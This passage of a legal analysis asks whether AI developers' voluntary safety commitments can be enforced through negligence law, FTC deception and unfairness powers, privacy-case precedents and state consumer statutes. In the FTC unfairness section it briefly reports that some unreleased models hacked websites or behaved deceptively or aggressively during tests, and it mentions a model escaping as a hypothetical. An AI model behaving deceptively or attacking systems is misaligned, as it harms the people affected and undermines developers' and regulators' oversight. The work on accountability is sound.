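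All of these negligence claims require an injury, and exposing people to a higher risk is not usually enough. Courts also generally refuse to compensate negligence claimants for financial losses that do not stem from injury to them or damage to their property. Claimants in federal court must also have standing, and the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm does not by itself give someone standing to sue for damages. A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support a claim for an injunction, but the claimant would need to know about the model and show that it was likely to harm them in particular.

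So if a company breaks the test promise and keeps the model on its own servers, probably nobody can sue it in negligence. If the model later escapes or a criminal steals it, the people it injures could use the broken promise as evidence, but they would also have to prove that the missing safeguards would have prevented their injuries. They could sue only after suffering the harm the promise was meant to prevent.

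## Can the Federal Trade Commission treat a broken commitment as deception?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC can enforce the ban on deception before a broken promise hurts anyone, and it does not have to show that a contract existed or that anyone relied on the promise. But only the FTC can sue under Section 5. A customer who thinks an AI company has broken a safety commitment can complain to the agency but cannot make it act.

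The FTC does not appear to have brought a case based on the White House or Seoul commitments. Whether it could win one depends mainly on how its deception test, which grew out of advertising and sales cases, applies to statements about how a company builds its models.

### The deception test

The FTC (1983) drew the test together from earlier cases in its *Policy Statement on Deception*. Two commissioners dissented, but a federal appeals court later cited the statement with approval and the agency still applies it. The FTC has to prove three things:

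1. The company made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material to what consumers choose or do about a product or service.

Because a claim need only be likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to find a particular consumer whom it fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in comments to the agency. Nor must the FTC prove actual injury, according to a legal outline from ANA (2025), the advertisers' trade association. Intent is not one of the three elements either, and federal appeals courts have held that the FTC does not have to prove it. This is a major advantage over a fraud claim. Musk's lawyers needed Brockman's private notes to show what he was thinking in 2017, whereas the FTC could win by comparing what a company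 published with what it did.

The FTC judges a statement by its "net impression", including what it implies. Accurate fine print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers would read it that way.

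Under this rule, vague wording protects a company much less than it does in contract law. The FTC could choose a reading that the company had violated, as long as enough reasonable consumers shared it.

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. But whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on its context. When a seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the agency rejected the puffery defense because the phrase appeared among other exaggerated claims and made them more believable. "We care deeply about safety" is probably puffery on its own, but it could add to the impression that a more specific claim creates.

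### The argument for enforcing the White House commitments

The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* (2023) argued, in the same month the commitments were first announced, that the FTC could already enforce them. Senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House. Several companies had then repeated them on their own websites, and some had explained how the commitments applied to their work. Although many clauses were vague, some were specific enough to act on, such as the promises to test models internally and externally for listed risks and to report the models' capabilities and limitations.

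The firm also pointed out that the FTC had often acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary codes, including programs for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. Those cases are a helpful precedent because the AI commitments are voluntary too. But the companies had typically claimed to be complying at the time, while most of the AI commitments are promises about the future, so the comparison works best once a company describes its current practice. Kelley Drye conceded that the commitments leave "wiggle room" and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, which means judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

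One objection is that the companies made their commitments to governments, not consumers. Kelley Drye answers that the FTC can act on promises made to consumers in a blog post or a public forum as well as in terms of service. This is convincing for OpenAI, which republished the White House list on its own site. It is less convincing for a company that left the announcement to the White House, since the FTC would have to treat a government press release as the company's own statement to its customers. The objection matters less for safety frameworks, which the companies publish themselves.

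If a company directs a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and gives the example of a prescription drug advertisement for doctors. Readers of a long safety framework are probably mostly researchers, officials and business customers. Some business customers can count as consumers under Section 5, but an informed buyer would notice a phrase such as "may consider pausing". A company therefore has a better defense if its qualifications appear in a technical document for specialists than in small print beneath a claim on a product page.

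### External testing before release

Suppose a company states on its website that outside experts test each of its major models for dangerous capabilities before release, then releases one that only its own staff have tested. This is close to the easiest case the FTC could bring, because the company made an express claim about its own practice and it was false.

A claim must be material to count as deceptive, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions to buy. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. In a 1972 case about Firestone tires, it said it required "scrupulous accuracy" in claims about safety. A company can rebut the presumption, perhaps with a survey showing that its customers do not care who tests its models. The FTC could respond with its own survey, testimony from customers, or evidence that people pay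 more for models that outsiders have tested.

The Firestone comparison is imperfect because an unsafe tire endangers the person who buys it, while testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a biological weapon mainly protects strangers. But the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified, so a customer who wants to buy from a careful developer, for whatever reason, is entitled to accurate information about how careful the developer is. A hospital or school that has to defend its choice of supplier may have a stronger reason to care.

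Deception could be hard to prove because the White House commitments do not say how long external testing must last, how independent the testers must be, or whether they need access to the final version of the model. If a contractor spent two days testing an early version, the company could say that external testing took place. The FTC would have to show that reasonable readers expected more, and it might need survey evidence or expert testimony to do so. The case would be much simpler if nobody outside the company had tested the model.

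A company might also argue that the model was outside the scope of its commitment, which in the July 2023 version covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier. That would be a good defense if the company had made the limit clear. If its own page promised testing for "our models" and stated the limit only in a linked document, the FTC could treat the limit as fine print.

### The test promise

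The promise to test is harder to treat as deception because it concerns future conduct. The FTC's policy statement defines a misrepresentation as a "statement contrary to fact", which a sincere promise is not. But it also lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices the agency has found deceptive. Its examples include sellers who did not deliver promptly or honor money-back guarantees as advertised. Those sellers had taken customers' money for what they promised, so a case against them is easier to make than one against an AI company whose subscribers still get a working chatbot.

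The FTC has a better argument if the promise stays on the company's website after the company has broken it. Someone who reads the page the next day will wrongly believe that the company is still keeping the promise. The company's sincerity when it first published the page does not matter. The case would cover the period from the breach until the company corrected the public impression, so a company that says nothing is more exposed than one that announces a change.

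The FTC could also examine whether the company had a way to tell when a model reached the threshold, as its promise implied. In advertising cases, the agency treats an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it, because consumers assume the advertiser has one. If the company had no evaluation that could detect the threshold, the promise could have been deceptive when it was published, even if no model had come near the threshold since.

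The company would probably reply that a model in training has no consumers. This is a good answer to a claim that the model is defective, but a deception case is about the company's statement. That statement might mislead people who buy its existing products partly because they trust the company to be careful with the next ones.

Materiality is the weakest part of the FTC's case, since the missing safeguards do not change the product the customer uses. The presumption that express claims are material would help, but a judge might doubt that many people choose a chatbot because of a capability threshold. The company's own sales documents could settle the matter. If its sales staff cite the safety framework when they bid for business, the company can hardly claim that buyers do not care about it.

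Many frameworks use discretionary wording that would be difficult to prove false. A company that said it "may consider" a pause can comply by considering one and deciding against it. The FTC would then need a more definite statement elsewhere, such as in an interview or on a product page, that gave consumers the impression of a firm limit.

A company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its framework as a contribution to public debate about AI. The government can ban misleading commercial speech, such as false advertising, but has much less power over other speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, partly because Nike was addressing potential customers about its own business. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case and then dismissed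 it without deciding the question. The California court's reasoning would suit a safety framework well, but its decision does not bind federal courts applying the First Amendment.

### Unfairness as an alternative

The FTC can also argue that the company's conduct was unfair, which does not require a misleading statement. *The FTC Is Regulating AI* (2023), by the law firm Holland & Knight, cites the statutory test: the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

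The unfairness test can reach a promise that was sincere when the company made it. Orkin, a pest-control company, promised in its contracts that customers' annual fees would not rise, then raised them for about 207,000 customers. The FTC found the increase unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in 1988. But Orkin's customers had contracts and paid more because of the breach. Breaking the test promise would not cause an AI company's customers such an obvious loss.

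Unfairness can also protect people who have never dealt with the company. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let users create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers, and the Ninth Circuit held the operator responsible for its part in the harm. An AI company that released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards might be in a similar position. The victims could not reasonably have avoided an attack involving a model they had never used, and the company's promise would be evidence that it thought the safeguards feasible.

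If the company keeps the model on its own servers, the FTC would have to show that substantial injury was likely, and a small chance of a catastrophe may not be enough. It would also have to weigh that risk against the benefits of a more capable model, a technical judgment on which experts disagree. Still, a model can do damage before release. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes several cases of models hacking websites, or behaving deceptively or aggressively during tests, before their developers had released them. If missing safeguards caused such an incident, the FTC could cite an actual injury, though it would still need to show that the injury was substantial.

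### What could the FTC order?

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or go to a federal court. The usual basis for going to court is section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes suits for an injunction (Fair, 2019). For decades the agency also used section 13(b) to get money back for consumers, until the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section does not authorize such awards. In that case, which concerned payday loans, a lower court had ordered the defendants to pay about $1.27 billion.

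| Remedy | When the FTC can get it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative order | After a settlement, or after it proves an unfair or deceptive practice | Bans the practice and can add duties such as outside audits |
| Court injunction under section 13(b) | The company is violating the law or is about to | Stops the practice, but no refunds since *AMG* |
| Refunds or damages under section 19 | The company broke an FTC rule, or the agency has a final order and proves that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Compensates consumers |
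| Civil penalties | Mainly when a company violates an existing order, or knowingly violates an FTC rule | Up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum set in January 2025 |

No FTC rule specifically covers AI safety promises, so a company that broke such a promise for the first time would probably not pay a penalty. To get refunds, the FTC would have to prove that a reasonable person would consider the conduct dishonest or fraudulent, and so would lose one of its main advantages, not having to prove dishonesty.

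An order against deception would not necessarily make the company keep its promise. The simplest order would forbid it to misrepresent its safety practices, and the company could comply by deleting the promise and training the model anyway. The FTC can ask for more if the extra requirements are reasonably related to the violation. Independent audits of the company's safety claims would fit that standard well. In some privacy settlements, the agency has made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. Deleting a model because it crossed a capability threshold would be harder to justify, because the company did not obtain the model by deceiving its customers.

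Penalties become more serious once an order is in place, and orders usually last 20 years. Each day that a violation continues can count as a separate one. At the January 2025 maximum, one violation a day for a year would come to about $19.4 million, which is not much for a company that trains frontier models. The total could be far higher if the FTC persuaded a court to count each misleading communication to a customer separately.

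### The 2026 investigation

In January 2025, staff at the FTC (2025) wrote that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond" the agency's immediate concerns. They preferred to focus on harms such as fraud, commercial surveillance and discrimination. They were describing priorities rather than the limits of Section 5, and those priorities have since shifted.

On September 30, 2026, a senior official described an industry-wide FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its stated purpose was to uncover potential dangers to consumers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it also covered METR. Section 5 generally does not apply to genuine nonprofits, so METR may be more useful to the FTC as a source of evidence than as a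 target.

Two weeks later, on October 14, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it can use before filing a case. Curi reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations later.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). This appears to be the latest step the agency has made public. Anthropic has told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

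The FTC has not explained its legal theory. It confirmed it was looking for potential consumer protection violations and declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It has not said whether the inquiry covers the White House or Seoul commitments. The requests would suit a deception case, because marketing materials show what a company told customers and the records of its safeguards show what it did. But the incidents could equally support an unfairness claim, and the request for privacy policies suggests the agency may be interested in how the companies handle personal data.

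Even so, the demands could reveal internal evaluations. If staff had recorded that a model had passed a threshold while the company's website said training would stop at that threshold, the agency could find out before deciding whether to sue.

The FTC also chooses its targets, and its choices can be political. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's AI task force. Curi reported that Anthropic had warned investors it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Another administration might lose interest in safety promises, and the public could not compel the FTC to enforce them.

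### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on July 7, proposes a new use of the agency's deception power. President Trump had ordered a statement on the subject in December 2025. The FTC announced that both commissioners who voted approved the request for comments. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

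According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC starts from the premise that AI companies have told users, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to do what the user asks as faithfully and accurately as possible. A company may therefore deceive its users if it secretly trains a model to pursue another objective, such as distorting factual answers to correct what the company sees as historical injustices. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations, would not violate Section 5 on their own, but misleading users about how often they occur could.

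Companies could avoid liability by disclosing the other objective, but a sentence in the terms of service might not be enough. The law firm Reed Smith writes in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* that the disclosures would have to be clear, conspicuous and repeated. Another firm, ZwillGen, noted exemptions for cybersecurity measures and for limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

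Many public comments were hostile. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that there is no neutral version of a model for the FTC to protect. Developers must decide which answers are better when they turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, and the groups consider those decisions protected speech. They asked readers to imagine the FTC requiring a newspaper to carry a prominent disclaimer if it put ideology ahead of accuracy.

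The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organizations signed, also urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argued that the agency wrongly equates removing bias with making a system less accurate.

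The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which generally favors lighter regulation, doubted that the companies had made the promise the FTC attributes to them. It quoted their warnings to users, including OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". These warnings are a good reply to complaints about honest mistakes but a weaker one to the FTC's main concern, because users cannot learn from a warning about mistakes that a developer has deliberately steered the model's answers.

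These critics accepted some enforcement against AI companies. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation agreed that the FTC has ample authority over companies' marketing claims and statements about security. ICLE agreed that false or misleading factual claims in marketing can violate Section 5. A false claim about external testing fits that description, and the FTC would not have to infer a promise from how companies generally sell chatbots.

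But the proposal could make some safety commitments riskier to keep. In the White House commitments, companies promised to prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. If a company used that research to change its model's answers without telling users, the FTC might call the change an undisclosed distortion. Refusals to answer dangerous questions could raise a similar issue if they fell outside the exemptions. A company would be safest telling users prominently what it has changed and why, although the FTC could then hold it to that explanation too.

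## What does the record of enforcing privacy policies show?

Privacy policies began much as AI safety commitments did. In the 1990s, internet companies published them voluntarily, partly to persuade the government not to regulate, and it was unclear whether they had any legal force. Since 1998, the FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception, and companies now study its cases to work out what they are allowed to do.

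*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) cites research finding that only 2% of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, but virtually all of the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001. According to the paper, the FTC encouraged this change by threatening to push for legislation. It let companies write their own rules and then enforced them. In theory, customers could also have enforced the policies through contract claims, but most of those claims failed, as the airline passengers' did.

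### GeoCities, Toysmart and Eli Lilly

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages for more than 1.8 million members. GeoCities asked new members for details such as income, occupation and marital status, and assured them that "we will NEVER give your information to anyone without your permission". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998), the company had passed members' information, including children's, to outsiders who used it for advertising that the members had not requested.

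GeoCities made its promise in the future tense, like the test promise. The FTC treated it as a statement about how GeoCities was using the information at the time, and alleged that it was false because the company was already sharing the information. That supports the similar argument about a test promise left online after a breach. But GeoCities settled without admitting it had broken the law, so no court decided whether the FTC's reading was correct.

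The settlement became final in 1999 and did not include a fine. GeoCities had to stop misrepresenting how it used personal information, post a clear privacy notice, get parents' consent before collecting children's data, and let existing members have their information deleted. According to the FTC, Commissioner Orson Swindle voted for the order but said he would not necessarily support the same requirements for other websites.

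Toysmart, an online toy store, promised never to share its customers' information, then tried to sell it when the business failed. The FTC sued in 2000 and agreed to a settlement that allowed a conditional sale. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented because he thought "never" should mean never. An AI company that broke an absolute promise might likewise negotiate a compromise with the agency.

Eli Lilly's promise was much vaguer. The drug company ran an email service that reminded people to take their medication, and its privacy policy said that it "respects the privacy of visitors" and had security measures. In June 2001 an employee emailed the subscribers to announce that the service was ending and put all 669 addresses in the "To:" line. Each subscriber could see who else had signed up through a website about Prozac, Lilly's antidepressant.

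The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), alleged deception even though it described the disclosure as unintentional. The FTC read the policy as implying that Lilly took appropriate steps to protect people's information. It alleged that Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee, had not tested the email program, and had broken some of its own written policies.

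An AI company could face a similar argument about the security of its model weights. If it describes some of its defenses and adds that it takes security seriously, the FTC could find an implied claim that the defenses are appropriate to the risk. The company's internal policies might then be evidence that this claim was false. However, Lilly had specifically claimed to have security measures. If it had written only that it respected privacy, it would have had a better chance of dismissing the statement as puffery.

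Lilly settled too. It had to set up a security program and review it in writing every year, according to the FTC, but it did not have to pay the agency. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had alerted the FTC after hearing from one of the patients, wanted a fine and compensation for the victims. Lilly also paid $160,000 to a group of states over the same email, according to E-TIPS's *Eli Lilly Fined for Accidental Disclosure of Personal Information* (2002).

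### False claims to follow a voluntary program

Several FTC cases involved principles that the company had not written. From 2000, a US company could bring personal data from Europe under the Safe Harbor program if it certified to the US Commerce Department that it followed seven privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but companies that joined accepted the FTC's authority to enforce the principles. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 and lasted until the European Union's highest court struck it down in 2020.

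Most of these cases were about membership. In 2017, for example, the FTC settled with three companies, Decusoft, Tru Communication and Md7, that claimed to take part in Privacy Shield but had never completed their certification. Such claims are easy to disprove because the Commerce Department publishes a list of members. These cases are a poor match for the AI commitments, because the companies did sign those and the harder question is whether they complied.

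The FTC's 2012 case against Facebook is more helpful because Facebook was a certified member of Safe Harbor. In its complaint, published in volume 154 of *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, the FTC alleged that Facebook had claimed to follow the Safe Harbor principles while breaking the two on notifying users and giving them a choice. An AI company that said it was honoring the White House commitments, but had not done the testing they require, would be in a similar position.

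Another count in the same complaint may be even closer to AI testing. Facebook charged app developers to take part in a "Verified Apps" program and told users that verified apps had passed a detailed review. The FTC alleged that Facebook did no more to check the security of these apps than it did for any others, which users had no way of seeing for themselves.

The resulting order barred Facebook (now Meta) from misrepresenting its compliance with any "privacy, security, or any other compliance program" sponsored by the government or a third party. This was part of a ban on misrepresenting the privacy or security of users' information, so it probably would not have covered a false claim about testing for biological weapons risks. The FTC could use similar language without that limit in an order against an AI developer. Such language could cover the White House commitments, which Meta has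 signed.

Facebook paid no penalty when it settled with the FTC in 2012, but it had to accept outside privacy assessments for 20 years (Orrick, *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook*, 2012). In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, over allegations that it had broken the 2012 order, mainly by misleading users about whether apps used by their friends could see their data. The FTC called this the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove, 2019) reported that critics thought it small compared with Facebook's profits.

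The new order also changed how Facebook was run. The company had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it, and keep a record of its decisions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter, with personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. An AI safety order could use the same structure, with a documented risk review before each training run or release. But Facebook accepted these terms in a settlement after breaking an earlier order, and the FTC would find it harder to impose them on a company that had not broken an order or agreed to settle.

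### Google's $22.5 million penalty

The closest precedent for enforcing the White House commitments is the FTC's 2012 case against Google. In October 2011, Google had settled charges that it broke its privacy promises when it launched its Buzz social network. The settlement order barred Google from misrepresenting, among other things, how much control people had over the collection of their information.

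The new case was about cookies, small files that advertisers can use to follow people from one website to another. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to opt out of one of its advertising cookies, because Safari blocked such cookies by default and this "effectively accomplishes the same thing". But according to the FTC (2012), Google placed the cookie on Safari users' computers for several months in 2011 and 2012. It used an exception in the browser's settings to place a temporary cookie, and Safari then accepted the other cookies from Google's DoubleClick advertising network.

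The FTC also pointed out that Google had advertised its membership of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code of conduct required members to disclose how they collected and used data. Google had not told Safari users the truth about this, so the FTC argued that Google's claim to follow the code was also misleading.

This part of the complaint supports Kelley Drye's comparison of the White House commitments with earlier voluntary codes. Google had joined the group voluntarily and told the public it was a member, and no statute required it to follow the code.

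The penalty, however, was for allegedly violating the 2011 order, since a first deception does not normally carry a penalty. Four of the five commissioners said $22.5 million was an appropriate remedy for misleading Safari users about how to avoid targeted advertising. The industry code does not appear in the FTC's summary of their reasoning. The 2011 order also covered false claims about following privacy programs, so the code could have supported a second violation, but nothing indicates that it increased the penalty.

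An AI company that broke a safety commitment for the first time would therefore be in Google's position in 2011, when Google had to accept an FTC order but paid nothing. Google and Meta have since been subject to long-running FTC orders, but those orders concern personal information, so a false statement about model testing would not generally be finable under them.

Google also denied liability. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted against the settlement because he doubted that a deal containing such a denial could be in the public interest. According to the FTC, a federal judge approved the settlement in November 2012 after a brief hearing. The judge was reviewing its terms and did not rule on whether Google had deceived anyone. The case is therefore good evidence of what the FTC is willing to allege, but much weaker evidence of what it could prove to a judge if the company contested the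 claims.

The $22.5 million penalty was also unlikely to worry Google. It was then the largest the FTC had obtained for violating one of its orders, but it equaled only about five hours of Google's revenue, which had been $37.9 billion the year before. The requirement to disable the cookies may have mattered more, because it stopped the conduct itself.

### Do settlements amount to law?

Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy settlements came to function like common law, the body of rules that judges build case by case. By early 2014 the agency had issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and companies had settled nearly all of them. A settlement formally binds only the company that signs it. But the FTC publishes its complaints and orders, Solove and Hartzog found few inconsistencies among them, and privacy lawyers study each new case to advise their clients. Former FTC officials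 told Solove and Hartzog that the agency could not pursue most offenders, so it chose cases partly to send a message to the rest of an industry.

This account of how companies behave is convincing and could also apply to AI. A single settlement over a false claim about external testing would probably make lawyers at every other developer check what their own company had published. The FTC would not need to bring many cases to have that effect. In privacy, it filed only about ten complaints a year on average between 1997 and early 2014, though the annual number rose from nine in 2002 to 24 in 2012.

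But Solove and Hartzog found only one privacy case under Section 5 that had produced a judicial opinion by the time they wrote, against a company that obtained and sold people's confidential phone records. They say companies settled because most faced no fine, a settlement let them avoid admitting wrongdoing, and litigation was expensive. David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told them that the staff would not bring a close case on data security. So the high settlement rate partly reflects how carefully the agency picked its cases and how little it asked for, and it does not show that courts would have accepted all of the agency's legal theories.

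The FTC had mixed results in the first major court tests. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which arose after hackers repeatedly broke into a hotel group's systems, a federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat poor data security as unfair. But the court agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's earlier consent orders were of little use in working out what the law required, because the companies that signed them had admitted nothing. It thought the complaints could still help to warn other companies, though it did not treat the settlements as precedent.

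Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the shortage of rulings. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, argued that the case-by-case method had failed and that the agency should issue formal guidelines. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time, but the article was mainly about competition law. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* instead urged the agency to move closer to a true common-law approach.

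*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) is a more serious problem for AI safety orders. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing company, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed the personal information of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found the company's security unfair and ordered it to set up a reasonable data security program. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that LabMD's negligence could be an unfair practice but threw out the order. The order did not tell LabMD to stop any particular act, and the court thought its standard of reasonableness was too indefinite to enforce.

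The decision limits what the FTC can order but doesn't change what counts as deception. An order to stop making false claims about testing would still be specific enough. So would an order to have an outside laboratory test every new model for a list of named risks before release. But an order to "maintain a reasonable AI safety program" would be vulnerable to challenge, and the FTC might be tempted to write one because experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate. Lilly's settlement required safeguards that were "reasonable and appropriate", and the same court might well have rejected that wording if Lilly had contested it.

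An AI developer also has more reason to fight than most of these companies had. Lilly could fix its email procedures without changing its business, but an order delaying a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars. One reason companies settled has also weakened. Solove and Hartzog noted that courts gave substantial deference to the FTC's interpretation of the law, but in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

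### How similar are safety commitments to privacy policies?

Privacy policies are addressed to users. Lilly, for example, put the link to its policy just above the button that subscribers pressed to submit their details. Safety frameworks mostly reach specialists, but few people read privacy policies either. Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that the FTC can have difficulty showing that an unread statement is material. The FTC still built its privacy enforcement program, though most of the companies it accused never made it prove materiality.

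Privacy promises are also easier to check than AI safety commitments. The FTC could establish whether GeoCities gave members' information to advertisers, but whether a company has reduced the risk of a biological attack to an acceptable level is a matter of judgment. The Lilly case suggests that the FTC can apply a vague standard such as "appropriate" security, but in that case it could point to ordinary precautions, such as testing a program before using it to email hundreds of patients. Vladeck said that the agency compared a company's conduct with industry standards in enforcement cases, and AI developers have fewer settled standards.

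The largest difference may be in how breaches are discovered. Lilly's subscribers found out when they opened the email. In Google's case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2012 on code that Google and other advertising companies had used, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree to Settle Charges*. Outsiders could examine that code because it ran in people's browsers, but they can't examine a model in training. The FTC relies heavily on consumer complaints and press reports to find cases, so it might not learn of a breach of the test promise unless an employee reported it or an investigation into something else uncovered it.

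Most of the privacy cases also involved specific people whose information the company had misused. The FTC does not need identifiable victims to prove deception, but they affect the remedy. When the agency sets a civil penalty, it considers the harm to consumers and the benefit to the company. If a developer skipped a promised evaluation and nothing went wrong, the harm might be close to zero. The FTC would have a stronger argument about the benefit, since releasing a model a month before rivals could be worth a great deal.

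Legislators also gradually made privacy policies compulsory. A 1999 federal law required financial institutions to give customers a privacy notice, and California later required commercial websites that collect its residents' personal information to post a policy. These laws gave the FTC more statements to enforce, and the companies they covered could not avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing. The White House and Seoul commitments created no such legal duty, although some newer AI laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

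### Does enforcement encourage companies to promise less?

If the FTC mainly punishes false statements, a company can protect itself by saying less. Solove and Hartzog point out that, in the early years, the FTC had nothing to enforce against a company that had no privacy policy and wasn't covered by a specific statute. As in negligence law, a strong promise could count against the company that made it.

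In an early example, GeoCities dropped its promise never to share information without permission. The privacy statement it used after its FTC settlement was announced, quoted in The Ethical Spectacle's *Is TRUSTe Trustworthy?*, said instead that the company released personal details, including names and addresses, of members who had chosen to receive promotional material. The change gave members more accurate information but not necessarily more privacy. An FTC attorney explained at the time that the agency was "not trying to tell them what their privacy policies ought to be".

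It is less clear that privacy policies in general have become vaguer. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) examined more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites and found that they doubled in length over two decades, while their median reading level rose by a full school grade. But a long policy can be very specific. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared policies from before and after the European Union's main data protection law took effect, and found that they had become more specific on average, although some covered more topics in less detail.

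Neither study isolates the effect of the FTC's deception cases, so they cannot show whether enforcement made companies more cautious. The European result does suggest that companies write more precisely when a law specifies what they must disclose. More precise wording would help in AI safety frameworks, where the discretionary phrases that Stelling and colleagues identified already give companies much of the protection they would get from saying nothing.

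The FTC can limit the problem somewhat by looking for implied claims, as it did with Lilly, and by using its unfairness power against companies that made no promise. Customers may also demand commitments, and a developer that deletes its safety framework has to explain the decision to the governments and businesses it wants as customers. But even a law that requires a company to publish a policy does not necessarily require a good one. A website can satisfy a pure disclosure rule by admitting that it sells everything it collects, and an AI developer could satisfy one by publishing a framework that never commits it to stop.

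## Can states, or regulators in Europe and Britain, act on a broken commitment?

Eli Lilly paid a group of states over its email mistake, though it paid the FTC nothing. Every state has a consumer-protection statute, and these laws generally let the state collect a penalty the first time a company deceives people. In 2026, ten states sued OpenAI, relying largely on these laws. The European Union and the UK each have a rule specifically for companies that break a voluntary code of conduct, but no regulator appears to have applied it to an AI safety promise.

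### Where state laws go further than Section 5

Lawyers often call the state statutes "little FTC Acts", because many copy the wording of Section 5 and direct judges to give weight to the FTC's interpretations. Florida's is typical. Its test for deception, as quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, is close to the FTC's but adds that the practice must be to the consumer's detriment. Most of the arguments about how the FTC would treat the test promise therefore apply to a state too, and a state would have the same difficulty showing that customers care about the promise.

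The main difference is in the penalties. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a company acts willfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California's usual maximum is $2,500 per violation, but the number of violations can be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. A court could use the same method against an AI company that made a false safety claim to millions of subscribers, although judges have wide discretion over the total.

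States also have many more enforcers. If the FTC loses interest in safety promises, any state attorney general can act without its permission. In California, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue as well. A state that lacks the staff for a large case can hire outside lawyers. Florida's complaint, for example, lists lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman alongside the state's own.

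### Can customers sue?

Many states also let consumers sue, which Section 5 does not. California has two main statutes. Its unfair competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under this law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to, and unlawful if it breaks another law, such as a state AI safety statute. The false advertising law bans untrue or misleading statements made to sell something, if the company knew or should have known they were misleading.

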